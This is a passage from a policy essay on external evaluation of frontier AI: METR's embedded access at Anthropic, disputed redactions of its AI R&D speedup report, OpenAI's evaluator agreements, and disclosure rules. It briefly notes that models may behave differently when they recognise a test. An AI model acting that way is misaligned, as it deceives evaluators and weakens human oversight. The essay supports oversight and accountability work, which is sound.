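The public still learned things from METR's access that it could not have learned from system cards. In September, Anthropic considered the rise in its index a one-time event. Once METR included newer unreleased models, a lasting change looked more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader who sees only the public models can still argue for a single jump, but that the internal models rule this out.

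METR also found that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private estimate. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

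Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy justifies not publishing the material, but doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. Byrne is right as far as Anthropic's stated reason goes, since a confidential copy would not help competitors unless someone leaked it.

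### The access agreements

Until recently, outside evaluators had much less to work with. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) still found that evaluators often got limited access, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

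Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

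Evaluators need this kind of access partly because models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to look inside a model, not just at its answers. But the public benefits from this access only if evaluators can publish what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem in September, three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and asked how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

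*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying, not that they made every judgment call correctly. Readers can then also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, concedes that METR doesn't fully meet this standard itself. In an earlier investigation, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. The November report falls well short of the standard because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

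Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, the team is small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it free tokens, which it also uses for other research. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

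These are serious weaknesses, but METR twice published conclusions in 2026 that were awkward for Anthropic, first about the survey and then about the warning threshold. That is some evidence of independent judgment, though it doesn't show what METR would do if a harsher finding put its access at risk. A second evaluator with the same files would be a better safeguard than any promise.

### Could disclosure rules backfire?

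Strict disclosure rules could discourage the testing they are meant to expose. Anthropic invited METR in, and a month after METR published its report, the company had to explain to a parliamentary committee why it wouldn't hand over the unredacted text. If Anthropic hadn't invited anyone, it would have had nothing to redact. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

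Tying the duty to disclose to published claims could reduce this risk. A developer that advertises a score would have to publish the results behind it, but could run private experiments without disclosing them. Developers could still hide bad results, so the rule would also need a registered list of planned tests. Even then, it wouldn't be enough for dangerous capabilities, because a developer might avoid making a claim by not testing. The law has to require tests for those capabilities, as the EU already does for the most capable models.

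A developer could also satisfy disclosure rules by completing every field on a form and still choose an easy test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning that companies can mislead the public with flawed evidence.

Publishing the underlying data makes accidental or careless misreporting harder than publishing only a prose description, because readers can check whether a file of 400 grades produces the published 62%. A dishonest developer could still invent the file, and detecting that requires a re-run or an evaluator who can see the original logs. Even accurate grades can come from a worthless test, so someone also has to read the questions.
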